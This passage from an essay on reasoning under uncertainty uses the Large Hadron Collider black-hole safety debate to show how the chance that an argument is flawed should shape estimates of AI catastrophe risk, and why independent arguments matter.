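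*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> that it would produce a disastrous black hole. No one can be that sure of having made no mistake. Ord and colleagues thought it overly bold, without a substantive argument, to put the risk below 0.15 per cent if the collider's safety report were wrong. But a flaw in the report wouldn't itself make a disaster possible, and physicists could reply that they had no independent reason to expect one, so the risk would be tiny even then.

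Ord and colleagues answer a similar worry, that dropping a pencil could destroy the world. Nobody can prove that it won't, but the same is true of *not* dropping it. Neither has a plausible mechanism for causing disaster, so the two chances balance. They also apply their argument to their own work. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and we should take the report's one in a billion at face value, the 10 per cent chance that they are right still brings the risk to about one in 10 million.

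The same calculation applies to both sides of the AI debate. Suppose a critic has an argument that, if sound, puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million. If she gives the argument a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, and would put the risk at 1 per cent without it, her overall estimate should be about 1 in 1,000. Suppose a pessimist has an argument that, if sound, puts the risk at 99 per cent. If he also gives his argument a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, and would put the risk at 10 per cent without it, his overall estimate should be about 90 per cent. The correction matters far more to the critic, because it multiplies her estimate by a thousand and lowers the pessimist's by less than a tenth.

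A critic can honestly defend a lower figure if she has several independent arguments. The safety study for the Geneva collider gave three arguments that any black holes it made would be harmless. They would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and natural collisions would already have shown that charged black holes are harmless. If neither of those arguments held, any black holes that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. A critic of AI catastrophe claims might argue that AI will stall, and that if it doesn't, people will keep it under control. If each argument has a 10 per cent chance of failing, independently of the other, both will fail only one time in a hundred. But if she believes both because she expects slow progress, faster progress could defeat both, and two arguments would give her little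 more protection against error than one.
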